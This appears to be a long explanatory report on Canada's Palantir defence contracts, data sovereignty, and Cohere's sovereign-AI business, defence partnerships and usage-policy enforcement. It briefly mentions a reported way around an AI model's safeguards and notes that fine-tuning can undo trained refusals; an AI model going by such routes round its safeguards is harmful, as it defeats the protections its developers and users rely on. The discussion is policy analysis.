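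On 9 June 2026 Yonah Martin, an opposition senator, asked why DND had reportedly understated the cost of a Palantir contract by about $30 million. In the Senate of Canada's *Question Period* (2026), Pierre Moreau, the government's representative in the Senate, replied that the contract had gone to a Canadian branch of Palantir after "an open and competitive bidding process". He was wrong if he meant the 2020 contract, the only known one that fits Martin's figure.

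### The newer contracts

Moreau may have been thinking of a smaller contract that Alex Ballingall of the Toronto Star had reported in late May. Documents released to Parliament in April, after another Conservative question, listed a "data integration and analytics platform subscription" from Palantir. It was worth just over $3.7 million and ran from June 2025 to June 2026.

DND bought the subscription through a call-up, which is an order under an existing supply arrangement. A supply arrangement sets the terms on which a company can sell to the government, but isn't itself a purchase. Palantir's Canadian subsidiary holds one with a stated value of zero, which it obtained through a competitive process, according to *TBIPS SA*, a page on CanadaBuys, the federal procurement site. It is unclear whether DND used that arrangement for this subscription. If it did, Moreau's answer was half right,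 because Palantir would have competed to become an approved supplier, but not necessarily for the $3.7 million order.

The IJF reported another purchase in July (Vescera and Clarke, 2026, *Defence department to buy Palantir software for $7.4 million each year*). The government said it had "inadvertently omitted" to announce the contract and that Palantir's software supports the air force's rescue operations.

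These licences may replace the $3.7 million subscription, which had just run out, at about twice the price. Or they may continue the special forces work, which has cost roughly $7.6 million a year on average since 2020. DND hasn't said which, so it isn't clear whether its annual spending on Palantir is going up.

This was also the third Palantir contract that the government had failed to announce on time, supposedly by accident. The entry for the 2019 trial carries a note that it was missing from an earlier disclosure, and DND blamed the website for the late disclosure of the 2020 contract. Three such mistakes involving the same controversial supplier suggest that DND was at best careless.

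The federal government also keeps contracts with other companies secret. It signed $5.4 billion in secret procurement contracts in the 2025–26 fiscal year (Clarke, 2026, *Feds signed $5.4 billion in secret procurement contracts last year*). The entire special forces contract, spread over six years, is worth less than 1% of that.

### The argument over data sovereignty

Critics objected on ethical grounds to Palantir's work for ICE and to its chief executive's politics, but in Ottawa the dispute was also about data sovereignty, meaning Canada's control over its own sensitive information. Jennifer Evans, of the consultancy PatternPulse AI, told Ballingall that the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, could force companies to hand data to the American government. The law covers data that US technology companies hold in other countries. Cosh (2026) noted in *National Defence Has Doubled New Contracts With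 U.S. Tech Giants* that Microsoft officials had admitted under oath in France that they could not guarantee data sovereignty against a US demand.

Evans's objection is serious for an ordinary cloud service, where the supplier holds the customer's data. It is weaker for Gotham if DND's description is right. Poulin told Hemmadi that the software ran only on closed, classified networks inside secure facilities, and that Palantir had no access to the information. Without access, Palantir couldn't easily hand the data over. But DND has not said where the platform in the 2025 subscription runs. If Palantir or a US cloud company hosts it, the objection applies fully to that contract.

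Keeping the data in Canada doesn't solve the harder problem of dependence. Alistair Vigier, who runs the Vancouver software company Caseway and would like to compete with Palantir, said in *The Canadian companies trying to break Palantir’s grip on intelligence software* (Reevely, 2026) that foreign suppliers could turn off Canada's core systems at any time. A closed network makes a sudden remote shutdown unlikely, but Palantir could still stop renewing licences, sending updates or providing engineers, and some of the amendments were for this kind of support.

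Defence Minister David McGuinty defended the $3.7 million deal at CANSEC, a military trade show in Ottawa. He called it a "legitimate procurement" and described Palantir Canada as "a Canadian company, subsidiary to Palantir global". That description is formally correct, and the official record of the 2019 contract also lists the vendor's country as Canada. But it doesn't answer the critics, who are worried about the American parent. McGuinty partly conceded the point by promising to look at data sovereignty.

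Avi Lewis, leader of the left-wing New Democratic Party (NDP), claimed that the special forces contract could threaten Prime Minister Carney's plans for data sovereignty. Vescera (2026) reported this in *NDP’s Lewis slams secret federal contract with Palantir* on 5 June, the day after BetaKit published Cohere's denial. Palantir called Lewis's comments "inaccurate and baseless". Given DND's account of the network, that is a reasonable reply to a claim that Palantir can see Canadian military data, but a poor one if sovereignty also means being able to do without a foreign supplier.

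### AI for All and the case for buying Canadian

AI for All, the national AI strategy Carney launched the week of Cohere's denial, calls the federal government a "strategic anchor customer" for Canadian AI, meaning a large, dependable buyer whose orders help young companies grow. About 12% of Canadian businesses use AI, and the government wants 60% to use it by 2034. The strategy includes $500 million for equity stakes in promising companies, $700 million for computing power, a scheme to certify trustworthy AI and a programme of public projects starting in health. A new Office of Digital Transformation is supposed to speed up federal purchases of AI.

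These details come from *Canada's AI strategy shouldn't include secret Palantir bills*, an opinion piece Vigier published later in June. He complains that none of this is a purchase order. He wrote that Ottawa was already buying AI, but from an American company and in secret, and that nothing in the strategy would stop it from continuing. The Ontario Provincial Police have also used Palantir's Gotham since 2015. Vigier wants every department to spend a fixed share of its AI budget on products under Canadian control and to publish the results each quarter. He also thinks government stakes in AI companies scare off other investors.

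Vigier admits he would profit from such a rule. His point about purchasing is still good, because a company like his needs customers more than a certificate. The quota is harder to defend, since it could require DND to buy software that isn't good enough.

One possible alternative to Gotham is Armoury, similar software made by Anvil, an Ottawa company with nearly 100 employees. In a demonstration for Reevely, an employee drew a box around part of the Arctic coast, and the screen showed a Chinese research ship, a radar station and a news story about a military operation, all drawn from different sources. Anvil has one publicly disclosed DND contract, worth just under $3 million, which is less than half of what DND will pay for a year of Palantir licences. Its chief executive, Samuel Witherspoon, hopes to displace Palantir in Canada someday but concedes that this would be difficult.

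Witherspoon's difficulty is that Canada has only one defence customer. If DND keeps extending its existing software, a rival can't build the track record that would justify choosing it. That is a strong argument for holding a competition, whoever wins. In 2020, DND could have said that hardly anyone else made such software, but that excuse is weaker now that there are companies like Anvil.

DND's best argument for staying with Palantir, which Sadiku made to the IJF, is that using the same software as NATO and Canada's allies makes it easier to work with them. But Reevely reported that Germany and France have shied away from Palantir's products, so a country can evidently belong to NATO without depending on them.

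The government has been leaning towards Canadian suppliers. Stephen Fuhr, the secretary of state for defence procurement, told MPs on 3 June that it aims to give Canadian firms 70% of defence acquisitions over the next decade, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on National Defence's *Evidence* (2026). Reevely reported in July that Fuhr had recently mused about having Canadian companies take over from Palantir. The effect on Palantir depends largely on what counts as a Canadian firm. If DND goes by McGuinty's description of Palantir Canada, it could meet the target without replacing Palantir.

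At the same hearing, James Bezan, a Conservative MP, complained that a bill setting up a new defence purchasing agency would let ministers hide behind national security when they exempt a supplier from competition. Fuhr replied that governments had always been able to do this, and that Parliament and the auditor general would still hold them to account. The Palantir contract casts some doubt on that, because Parliament had asked about it and received a figure $30 million too low.

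However, DND's spending on American technology has so far risen. Cosh calculated that DND signed $67.7 million in new contracts with Microsoft, Amazon and Google between January and early October 2026, up from $30.3 million in all of 2025. Those figures exclude Palantir, which accounts for a fairly small part of DND's reliance on American technology. A strict buy-Canadian rule would not make Cohere a replacement for Palantir, because DND would still need a way to connect its intelligence databases.

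## Why would a link to Palantir matter to a seller of sovereign AI?

A partnership with Palantir, an American company, would have seemed at odds with Cohere's case for choosing it over larger American rivals. Cohere tells governments and regulated companies, such as banks, that they should not depend on AI that a foreign state can cut off. Whether selling through Palantir would weaken that argument depends on what sovereignty means and how the sale is set up.

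### The case against renting AI

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, compares the usual way of buying AI to renting. The customer sends questions over the internet to a model on the supplier's servers, and the supplier can cut off access by choice or because a government orders it to. "You can absolutely just have access revoked," he says in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026).

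Gomez wants customers to hold the model themselves through private deployment, which he says can leave Cohere unable to revoke the service. This is a stronger promise than privacy, because a supplier that can't read a customer's data might still be able to cut off the customer's access.

He also says that a country needs control over the data centres and chips, which is much harder. The United States and China together have 90% of the world's computing power, according to Epoch AI, a research group whose figures Nolan cites. Gomez accepts that most countries will never own every layer, and wants democracies to share capacity and back a few "champions". That may be sensible, but it would also benefit Cohere, which is one of very few candidates.

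Frosst defines sovereignty more loosely, as autonomy, which readily allows foreign partners. "Sovereignty doesn't mean isolation," he said in BetaKit's *Canada’s AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls*, crediting the line to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister.

The pitch seems to be working. Gomez has said that roughly 80% of Cohere's revenue came from the United States last year and that the share had fallen below half by early 2026. According to *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026), Cohere also claims 300 customers, 20 times as many as a year earlier. These are the company's own figures, and some of those customers presumably just wanted a model that suited their work.

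### The June restriction on Anthropic's models

The week after BetaKit published Cohere's denial, the US government cited national security in an export control order against foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic responded by cutting off access to both for all customers. It said the order contained no specific details and guessed that officials had learned of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Riehl (2026), in *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*.

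Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, told Bloomberg on 15 June that the company had since received a "huge number of inbounds", meaning inquiries from businesses and governments. Those inquiries may not lead to contracts, and Pineau had a clear incentive to publicize them, but Augure, another Toronto AI company, reported a similar increase.

Frosst made the argument in his podcast interview with BetaKit, recorded before the order. If a single country supplies all your technology and sometimes shuts off access, he said, "that's not a foundation you can build on".

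The episode supports him, because a government did cut off a commercial AI model at short notice, and a customer with a copy of another model on its own servers could have carried on working. But American customers lost Fable 5 too, so buying from a domestic supplier would not have helped them. The danger comes partly from foreign governments and partly from renting access to a model instead of running a copy. A German company that used a model on Cohere's servers in Canada would be similarly exposed to orders from the Canadian government, though it might worry about them less.

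The order came after the denial, so it can't have prompted Cohere's statement. But it made the question more important, since a customer turning to Cohere to escape Washington's control would have good reason to ask about Palantir.

### Cohere's public money

Canadian taxpayers also had an interest in whether Cohere had a partnership with Palantir. The 2024 federal budget included $2.4 billion (amounts are in Canadian dollars unless marked otherwise) to expand computing capacity, help businesses adopt AI and launch a safety institute, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025). The money was for the whole industry, and the release does not give Cohere's share.

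The same release announced the August 2025 memorandum of understanding that the Lemmy user later posted beside the TechCrunch report. Solomon and Joël Lightbound, the procurement minister, signed it for the government. The two sides agreed to explore uses for Cohere's technology across the public service and to build Canada's ability to use and export AI. The release mentions no price or purchase. The memorandum was mainly a public endorsement, which is very valuable to a company that sells to governments.

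Public institutions were also buying shares in Cohere. Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025) reported that the Business Development Bank of Canada, which the federal government owns, and Nexxus Capital Management together committed US$100 million in September 2025. The Public Sector Pension Investment Board, which invests federal employees' pensions, was already a shareholder.

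On 29 October 2026, Carney announced that the government would itself invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere, or about US$1.14 billion according to Chang (2026) in *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence*. The investment is probably the largest federal equity investment ever made in a single private technology company, according to BetaKit's *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (2026).

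Under the official terms from the Prime Minister of Canada, the government will pay in stages and Cohere will report regularly on its progress. By 2030, Cohere must create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least $1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure there. It must also invest in Canadian research partnerships, keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada.

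That last promise is narrower than a promise to stay Canadian. The published terms don't require Canadians to own most of the shares, and they don't rule out a second headquarters abroad. They also don't limit Cohere's partners or customers, so they wouldn't prevent a deal with Palantir.

The stake is also too small to give Ottawa control on its own. Trinh gives Cohere's valuation as $36 billion. If that is in Canadian dollars, as the rest of the article suggests, the full $1.6 billion would buy 4% to 5% of the company. The government may have negotiated special rights, such as a veto over a sale, but in early November venture capitalists were still asking BetaKit what control the government had obtained and which milestones Cohere had to meet.

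Solomon has defended the investment as a way to stop promising companies from selling to foreign buyers or moving to the United States. In *Why Canada invested in Cohere*, Soltys (2026) quotes him as saying that Canada won't wait for others to build AI, "maybe people we don't know or don't trust". Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada criticized this approach because Ottawa is becoming the owner, funder, customer and regulator of the same companies. If Cohere took on an embarrassing partner, the government would have to judge the deal as a regulator while holding shares that might gain from it.

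The stake was still months away when Cohere denied the partnership, but that same week the federal government had committed to investing in promising companies under its AI for All strategy. Cohere was the obvious candidate. Industry minister Mélanie Joly had said in 2025, "We will build Cohere". The company had a lot to lose in Ottawa from a link to Palantir, though that is no reason to think the denial was false.

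### The merger with Aleph Alpha

Cohere was also courting the German government. In February 2026 Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI cooperation and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). In April Cohere announced a plan to combine with Aleph Alpha, a German company that builds small language models for businesses and government agencies.

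The companies call the deal a merger, but a person familiar with it told BetaKit that Cohere, the larger company, was buying Aleph Alpha. The division of shares supports that description. Mukherjee and Pasquini reported for Reuters, citing the German newspaper Handelsblatt, that Cohere's shareholders are to receive about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%. Schwarz Group, the German owner of the Lidl supermarkets and a shareholder in Aleph Alpha, pledged another €500 million.

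The Financial Times put the value of the combined company at around US$20 billion. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, Cohere alone had been worth about US$7 billion the previous September, and its 2025 revenue was US$240 million. The combined valuation is more than 80 times that revenue, which only makes sense if investors expect very rapid growth. The companies expect much of that growth to come from sovereign AI. Their April announcement, Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse*, cites a McKinsey estimate that sovereign needs account for nearly $600 billion of a future market of more than $1 trillion a year.

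According to heise online's *A political marriage?*, the German government backed the deal and intended to become a key customer. Given Germany's wariness of Palantir, this gave Cohere another reason to avoid association with the company.

The deal with Aleph Alpha has changed where Cohere says it will be based. In April Cohere said the combined firm would have its headquarters in Canada and remain Canadian-owned, as Hemmadi (2026) reported. By the time the two companies signed a definitive agreement on 16 September, they planned to have headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin. Gomez would stay on as chief executive, and Aleph Alpha executives would become chief operating officer and chief research officer. A Toronto headquarters is enough to meet the terms of Ottawa's investment.

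Cohere said in September the transaction still needed final regulatory approvals, and the companies expected to close it before the end of the year. On 29 October the transaction was "in the final steps", according to BetaKit's *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (2026).

### Four tests of sovereignty

The looseness of the term "sovereign AI" lets governments and companies claim progress without committing to its more demanding forms, as Nolan notes. It helps to separate four tests:

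- Ownership: who owns the supplier, and could therefore sell it or change its direction?
- Legal jurisdiction: which governments can give the supplier orders?
- Location of data: in which country are the customer's records?
- Control over running the model: who can switch it off, change it or withdraw the right to use it?

Cohere has more than 60 investors, including Canadian and American companies. Two Canadian firms, Radical Ventures and Inovia Capital, led its August 2025 funding round, and the American companies Nvidia, AMD and Salesforce also took part, the last two through their venture arms, according to Torys' *AI firm Cohere raises US$500 million* (2025). The investor lists don't give ownership percentages, so they don't show whether Canadians own most of the company.

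Ownership can decide who gets a contract. The European Union is drafting a Cloud and AI Development Act with four tiers of sovereignty for sensitive public work (Stan, 2026, *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada*). The highest tier requires EU ownership and control, staff who are EU nationals, and independence from other countries' laws. A company 90% owned by Cohere's present shareholders would struggle to qualify, with or without a link to Palantir. A Canadian customer might be happy with the same company, because sovereignty is relative to a particular country.

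On jurisdiction, Cohere is under Canadian law because it is incorporated in Canada, but it does so much business in the United States that it can't ignore US law either. The last two tests depend on how the customer deploys the model. Private deployment passes both, while a model on someone else's servers may pass neither.

### A sale through Palantir

Palantir would be a reseller if it sold a Cohere model as part of a Foundry subscription, for example to a provincial health agency that wanted to summarise patients' records. There is no evidence that Palantir has ever sold Cohere's models this way.

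The agency could choose between two arrangements. Palantir could host Foundry and the model for it at a data centre in Canada, or the agency could run both on its own servers with no outside connection. The results differ:

| Test | Palantir hosts the system in Canada | The agency runs it on isolated servers |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Cohere's result is unchanged, but Foundry fails | Cohere's result is unchanged, but Foundry fails |
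| Legal jurisdiction | Fails | Fails in part |
| Location of data | Passes | Passes |
| Control over running the model | Fails | Passes, if the licence is secure |

Reselling Cohere's models would not give Palantir a stake in Cohere, so Cohere would remain as Canadian as before. But the agency's system would include a large American component. A buyer that requires Canadian ownership throughout would have to reject that system, though it would also have trouble finding Canadian chips.

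A sale through Palantir would do the most damage on jurisdiction. If Palantir hosted the system, the US government could use the CLOUD Act to demand patients' records held in Canada. It could also make Palantir shut the agency out, with an order like the one against Anthropic. Isolated servers would remove both dangers but, as with DND's closed network, the agency would still depend on Palantir for licences and support, and Washington could forbid Palantir to provide them.

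The agency's data would stay in Canada in both cases, so location alone is a poor guide to who can get at the records.

Control over the model depends on both who hosts it and who grants the right to use it. A hosting company can stop running it. If the model ran on isolated servers, nobody outside the agency could switch it off, but the agency would still need a legal right to use it, which in this example comes from Palantir. If the contract with Palantir ended, the agency might have a working model that it was no longer allowed to run.

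The agency could avoid this by licensing the model directly from Cohere and buying only Foundry from Palantir, as the bank in the earlier example did. Losing Palantir would still be a serious disruption, because the agency would lose the software that finds and links the records, but it would keep the model. It could then connect the model to another company's software without asking Palantir or the US government.

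### Would the partner matter if the customer held the model?

Critics could use Gomez's own words against such a deal. He said of AI, "You need to fully control it," referring to the whole chain of components. A health agency that needs Palantir's software every time it queries the model doesn't fully control its system, wherever the model runs. The agency would have turned to Cohere to escape one dependence on American technology, and the purchase would have created another.

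A large reselling deal could also affect customers who had never dealt with Palantir. If Palantir brought in a big share of Cohere's sales, Cohere would have a reason to design its products around Palantir's customers and to avoid upsetting Washington. This would eventually affect even customers with a private copy of Cohere's model. They are protected from a sudden cut-off, but they depend on Cohere for new versions, and a model without updates soon falls behind. The 2024 pilot did not make Cohere dependent on Palantir if, as Cohere says, it was short and earned nothing.

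The opposing view is that private deployment preserves the customer's control whoever the partner is. If a model runs on an isolated server, Palantir's role in arranging the sale doesn't make it possible to shut the model down remotely. Cohere already works with American companies, including Oracle and Dell, and Nvidia has invested in it. If one American partner were enough to defeat Cohere's claim to sovereignty, these existing ties would already have done so.

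No middle-sized country can avoid such ties at present. Goldman (2026) reports in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* that Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, has argued that these countries' share in the benefits of AI depends on computing power, much of which comes from supply chains under American or Chinese control. Canada could at least achieve sovereignty as Frosst defines it, which is autonomy.

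The defenders are right about the isolated system, provided that the customer has its own licence from Cohere, but wrong if they mean that the partner never matters. A system that Palantir hosts would expose the customer to the risk that Cohere warns about. The comparison with Dell is also too generous, because a customer owns the Dell server it buys and can keep using it if relations with Dell break down. Foundry needs a continuing licence, and it would handle the same sensitive records as the model.

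Cohere's customers can reach its models through Amazon's cloud, which, like Palantir, is subject to US law, so that option has much the same weakness as a system hosted by Palantir. Yet the posts that Cohere answered in June were about Palantir. Sovereignty alone doesn't explain this, and the most likely reason is what Palantir's government customers do with its software. Private deployment doesn't address objections to those uses and may strengthen them, because Cohere would have no technical means of taking a model back from a customer that misused it.

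## Which military work does Cohere accept?

Cohere told BetaKit that it did not work with Palantir, but it does accept military work and never said otherwise. In the six months before the denial, it announced arrangements with five foreign defence companies, the last less than two weeks before. Most of these cover work that Cohere hopes to do. Only the arrangement with Thales, a French company, has led to an announced project for the Canadian navy.

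### Five arrangements

A contract normally obliges one side to supply something and the other to pay for it. A memorandum of understanding usually records only that two organisations intend to cooperate. In a teaming agreement, companies agree to pursue a bid together, often before either has anything to sell.

| Partner | Announced | Task | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thales Canada | December 2025 | Maintenance and support of Canadian naval ships | Contract of undisclosed value |
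| ThyssenKrupp Marine Systems (TKMS), Germany | January 2026 | Decision support, onboard information and training for submarines | Teaming agreement for research, prototypes and evaluation |
| Hanwha Ocean and Hanwha Systems, South Korea | January 2026 | AI models for submarines and shipyards | Memorandum to explore collaboration |
| Saab, Sweden | March 2026 | Data processing and maintenance tools for GlobalEye surveillance aircraft | Non-binding memorandum |
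| Indra, Spain | May 2026 | Analysis and mission planning for multinational operations, among other things | Memorandum |

TKMS (2026) described an agreement with Cohere to "jointly explore" the use of AI in Canada's next submarines. BetaKit overstated this agreement when it wrote in June that Cohere had contracts with both Thales and TKMS.

*Cohere signs deal with Thales to use its AI* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that Thales maintains more than 100 Canadian vessels, from Arctic patrol ships to tugboats. The navy's plans called for technology to help schedule preventive maintenance, get spare parts to the right place and train repair workers. An AI agent might read a fault report, find the relevant page of the manual, check whether the part is in stock and draft a work order for a technician to approve.

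In October 2026 Thales announced a new task under one of its navy support contracts. Thales and Cohere are to use AI agents in the navy's maintenance and support work for the first time, with people overseeing them. The navy's contract is with Thales, and Cohere is Thales's supplier, so Cohere reaches a military customer through a foreign defence contractor. This is roughly what people suspected it of doing with Palantir.

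In Thales's original announcement of the partnership, Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang said the system would "analyze complex naval environments in real time" and provide intelligence "at operational speed". That was closer to combat than the October project, which Zhang described mostly as a way to save sailors from administrative work.

The submarine agreements have produced less. TKMS and Hanwha were the two finalists to supply Canada with up to 12 submarines, and Cohere signed with both within two weeks. Hanwha (2026) described plans to develop models jointly, including some that handle images as well as text. But it used the word "binding" only for the memorandum it announced with Algoma Steel the same day, not for the one with Cohere.

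Carney chose TKMS as the preferred supplier on 6 July, but the company hasn't yet sold Canada any submarines that could run Cohere's models. Canada wants to sign contracts by the end of 2027 and may turn to Hanwha if the talks fail, according to Xinhua's *Canada names Germany's TKMS preferred supplier for historic submarine procurement* (2026).

Saab's GlobalEye is a business jet built by Bombardier of Montreal and equipped to detect objects in the air, at sea and on land. Saab said that it and Cohere had identified initial pilot projects, and that the software would run on the aircraft operator's own systems. Army Recognition's *Saab and Cohere launch AI upgrade for GlobalEye early warning aircraft* describes the memorandum as non-binding. By late September Ottawa had named Saab its preferred supplier and agreed on a term sheet, also non-binding, according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa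 takes next step in negotiations* (2026).

Most of the Indra memorandum concerns civilian work, such as models that handle Catalan and Basque, but it also covers tools for planning missions and helping allied forces work together, in exercises and real operations (Cohere, *Announcing strategic MOUs with Indra Group and Multiverse Computing*, 2026). Mission planning is very different from ordering spare parts, and Cohere has not explained what its models would contribute.

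Hemmadi reported that Cohere has also had a contract with the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's cyber intelligence agency. The nature of that work is unclear.

### Why foreign arms makers want a Canadian partner

Canada's Industrial and Technological Benefits Policy requires a company that wins a defence contract to do business in Canada equal to the contract's value, according to BetaKit's *Cohere announces partnership with Thales Canada amid defence tech push*. For example, a foreign manufacturer that sells Ottawa $1 billion of aircraft must do $1 billion of business in Canada. Buying software from a Canadian supplier can count toward that amount.

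In late 2025, Thales still had about $21.3 million of obligations to meet, and a spokesperson told Hemmadi that the Cohere contract would help. Saab called its memorandum "directly connected" to the sale it hoped to make in Canada. Hanwha signed with Cohere at an event where it also signed with steel, satellite and camera companies, and The Korea Times (2026) linked the agreements to Ottawa's "Buy Canadian" policy.

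A bidder that wants a Canadian language model has few suppliers to choose from. According to Fortune (2026), Cohere and the French company Mistral are among the few prominent developers of large models outside the United States and China. This helps explain why Cohere became a "go-to partner" for large defence contractors, as Hemmadi (2026) called it in *Cohere to work with Saab on AI for military aircraft*.

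The arrangement also suits Cohere. BetaKit's *Cohere teams up with Swedish defence firm Saab on AI* pointed out that by working with both submarine bidders, Cohere could have a role whichever one won. This is good business, but it makes the agreements weak evidence of what militaries want from Cohere's models. A memorandum costs a bidder very little and gives it a Canadian partner to show the government. It would be much stronger evidence if TKMS or Saab bought something from Cohere after winning an order.

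### What the usage policy forbids

Cohere's *Usage Policy* applies to all its products. The company last updated it on 21 November 2024, more than a year before announcing the Thales deal, and still had that version posted in September 2026. The policy does not mention armed forces or war. By contrast, a November 2025 copy of Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* listed "military and warfare" among its high-risk subjects.

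Cohere's weapons clause bars customers from using its products for anything related to the "production, sale, trafficking, or marketing of weapons", but doesn't mention using a weapon. Read literally, it prohibits using Cohere's models to help a factory build a torpedo, but any ban on using them to help a crew decide when to fire one would have to come from other clauses.

This is hard to reconcile with the submarine work. The Government of Canada (2025) listed "lethality" among the key capabilities it wanted in its new fleet, and the Hanwha memorandum covers making shipyards more efficient. If an armed submarine is a weapon, a model that helps build one is related to the production of weapons. Cohere could reply that a submarine is a vessel rather than a weapon, or that the clause is about illegal arms dealing, since it groups weapons with controlled substances. The second reading is plausible,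 but Cohere hasn't published an interpretation.

A broader and more important clause, on "High Risk Activities", rules out activities where the use or failure of Cohere's technology could reasonably be expected to result in death, injury or severe damage to property. This should cover choosing targets for an air strike. It arguably also covers decision support on a submarine, because a bad answer could kill the crew.

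Cohere exempts back-office uses such as summarising documents and searching internal knowledge. An agent that orders spare parts for the navy probably qualifies. The exemption would be much harder to claim if the navy relied on the same agent to judge whether a cracked valve was safe.

The high-risk clause has no exception for governments. Cohere can authorise limited exceptions for research, which might cover prototypes with TKMS but not a submarine in service. Unless Cohere reads the clause narrowly, it would have to keep its models out of dangerous decisions on board or agree different terms with military customers. It has not said which it intends to do.

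Cohere forbids "illegal profiling or surveillance" and gives examples including spyware, communications surveillance and predictive policing, which it defines as assessing the risk that a person will commit a crime. It isn't clear whether Cohere forbids these only when they are illegal. If so, a government could authorise the surveillance by law and stay within Cohere's rules. Either way, Cohere presumably allows the GlobalEye's ordinary job of watching for ships and aircraft.

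Cohere also forbids unlawful tracking of a person's location, and automated decisions about individuals in areas such as migration and law enforcement. The policy would forbid ICE from leaving deportation decisions to a model, for example. But if the model only ranked people and an agent made the final choice, ICE could argue that the decision wasn't automated. Cohere's policy doesn't mention autonomous weapons, whereas Anthropic, whose dispute with the Pentagon was over two specific limits, had named the uses it would refuse.

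### Enforcing the rules on someone else's server

Cohere's stated remedy is to restrict, suspend or terminate a customer's access if it learns of a violation. This is fairly simple on Cohere's own servers, but private deployment makes it harder to learn of a violation and to act on it.

Suppose a navy installs a Cohere model on a ship to answer questions about engine manuals. Two years later, an officer connects it to the ship's sensors and asks it to rank nearby vessels as targets. The questions and answers never leave the ship, so Cohere would find out only if somebody told the company, and a sailor who did might be disclosing classified information.

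Even then, Cohere couldn't turn the model off remotely. It could end the licence and sue, or refuse to supply updates and engineers. These are serious threats to a bank, but a navy at war could ignore them for some time.

A supplier has better options before it delivers the model:

- It can write the permitted tasks into the contract, so that the customer needs consent to add others.
- It can require the customer to keep logs and let an inspector with security clearance read them.
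- It can train the model to refuse certain requests, although a customer that can fine-tune the model may be able to undo this.
- It can issue a licence key that expires, so that the model stops working unless the supplier renews it.

The expiring key would be the most effective, but it would let Cohere cut customers off, which Gomez tells them to avoid. Inspection is a better compromise because the customer keeps control of the model. It should also be practical, since Cohere may already have people who could do it. The company's job posting for its public sector team required Canadian citizenship and preferred top-secret clearance. Cohere hasn't disclosed whether any of its defence agreements allow inspections.

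Customers that build applications on Cohere's models must hold their own users to substantially similar rules, so Thales, as the contractor, would have to pass the restrictions on to the navy. Cohere would then depend on Thales to notice and report any problem, even though reporting it could upset a much larger customer.

Like many other developers, Cohere publishes little about enforcement. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that only three of ten leading developers examined in 2023 disclosed how they enforced their policies. Those figures are old, and the sample included companies that mostly ran models on their own or a partner's servers.

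In May 2026 Cohere open-sourced Command A+, which it described as its most advanced model so far (Hemmadi, 2026, *Cohere eyes Spanish team-ups as Ottawa and Madrid vow AI collaboration*). Cohere has a separate acceptable use policy for models from its research lab, which forbids engaging in or promoting violence. But people who download a model don't use it through a Cohere account, so Cohere can't enforce the policy by suspending them.

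### How Cohere chooses its customers

Cohere's main safeguard is therefore its choice of customers. BetaKit asked how the company chooses them but reported no answer, and the founders haven't explained it in their public statements.

Gomez has talked mostly about who will want to buy. In December 2025 he predicted that liberal democracies would choose Canadian and American over Chinese technology, as Hemmadi reported. At the announcement with Indra, he said that almost everyone depended on one country for technology and that this had to change. He did not commit Cohere to selling only to democracies in either remark.

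Frosst came closer to a principle in an interview with CIFAR (2026), a Canadian research organisation, where he framed the question as whether technology "empower[s] us under our own control" or disempowers us under somebody else's. That test is sensible for a buyer but poor for a seller, because a police force with full control of its model would pass, whatever it did to the people it policed.

Zhang has spoken more about how the military should use AI. He called the Thales deal a step in "responsibly deploying AI for national defence" and later said that navy personnel would stay "firmly in control". Requiring human control would rule out a system that fired without approval. But Zhang was describing one project, and he didn't say that Cohere would require human control from every military customer.

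In the introduction to its June podcast with Frosst, BetaKit wrote that Cohere does not control how customers use its models. This is BetaKit's summary, not a quotation from Frosst, but it is consistent with how Cohere sells private deployment.

Nothing Cohere has published would exclude Palantir. The usage policy restricts what customers do and doesn't bar any company or type of company. Palantir could buy a Cohere model to help a manufacturer search its maintenance records without either company breaking the policy. Using the model to select targets through Maven would appear to break it, as would letting the model decide whom ICE should deport. If Palantir resold the model, it would have to impose similar limits on its own customers.

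Cohere also doesn't seem to object to American defence suppliers in general. It has partnered with Second Front Systems, a US defence software company that works for the Pentagon, according to BetaKit. Cohere may have a private rule against Palantir, but the published parts of its June statement don't mention one.

### The arguments over this work

The case for the naval maintenance work is good. Canada legitimately needs a navy, and according to Xinhua, only one of its four submarines was seaworthy in July. Software that gets ships repaired sooner is useful even if Canada never fights a war. If the armed forces will use language models anyway, a Canadian model on their own servers leaves them less dependent on Washington than an American one in the cloud.

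Supporters could add that refusing would achieve little, because DND would buy from another supplier. This is true, but the same reasoning would justify selling almost anything to almost anyone. It works better as an argument about dependence on the United States, since the other supplier would probably be American.

Pacifists will object to all of this work, because a well-maintained warship is better at fighting. Someone who accepts that Canada needs a navy can still worry that the work will drift from maintenance into combat. In its October announcement, Thales raised the possibility that AI agents could later support "faster operational planning". Each step might seem small, and Cohere might not see the customer take it under private deployment.

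Exports are a further problem. Saab wants the technology to serve current and future GlobalEye operators in other countries, and a Hanwha executive spoke of showing what the partnership could do in "the global defense market". Canadians who support Cohere's work for their own navy haven't necessarily agreed to help every air force that buys a Saab aircraft. Cohere hasn't said whether it could veto a buyer.

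The defence work Cohere has announced so far is very different from Palantir's targeting and deportation software, but Cohere's published rules would allow it to take on much more similar work.
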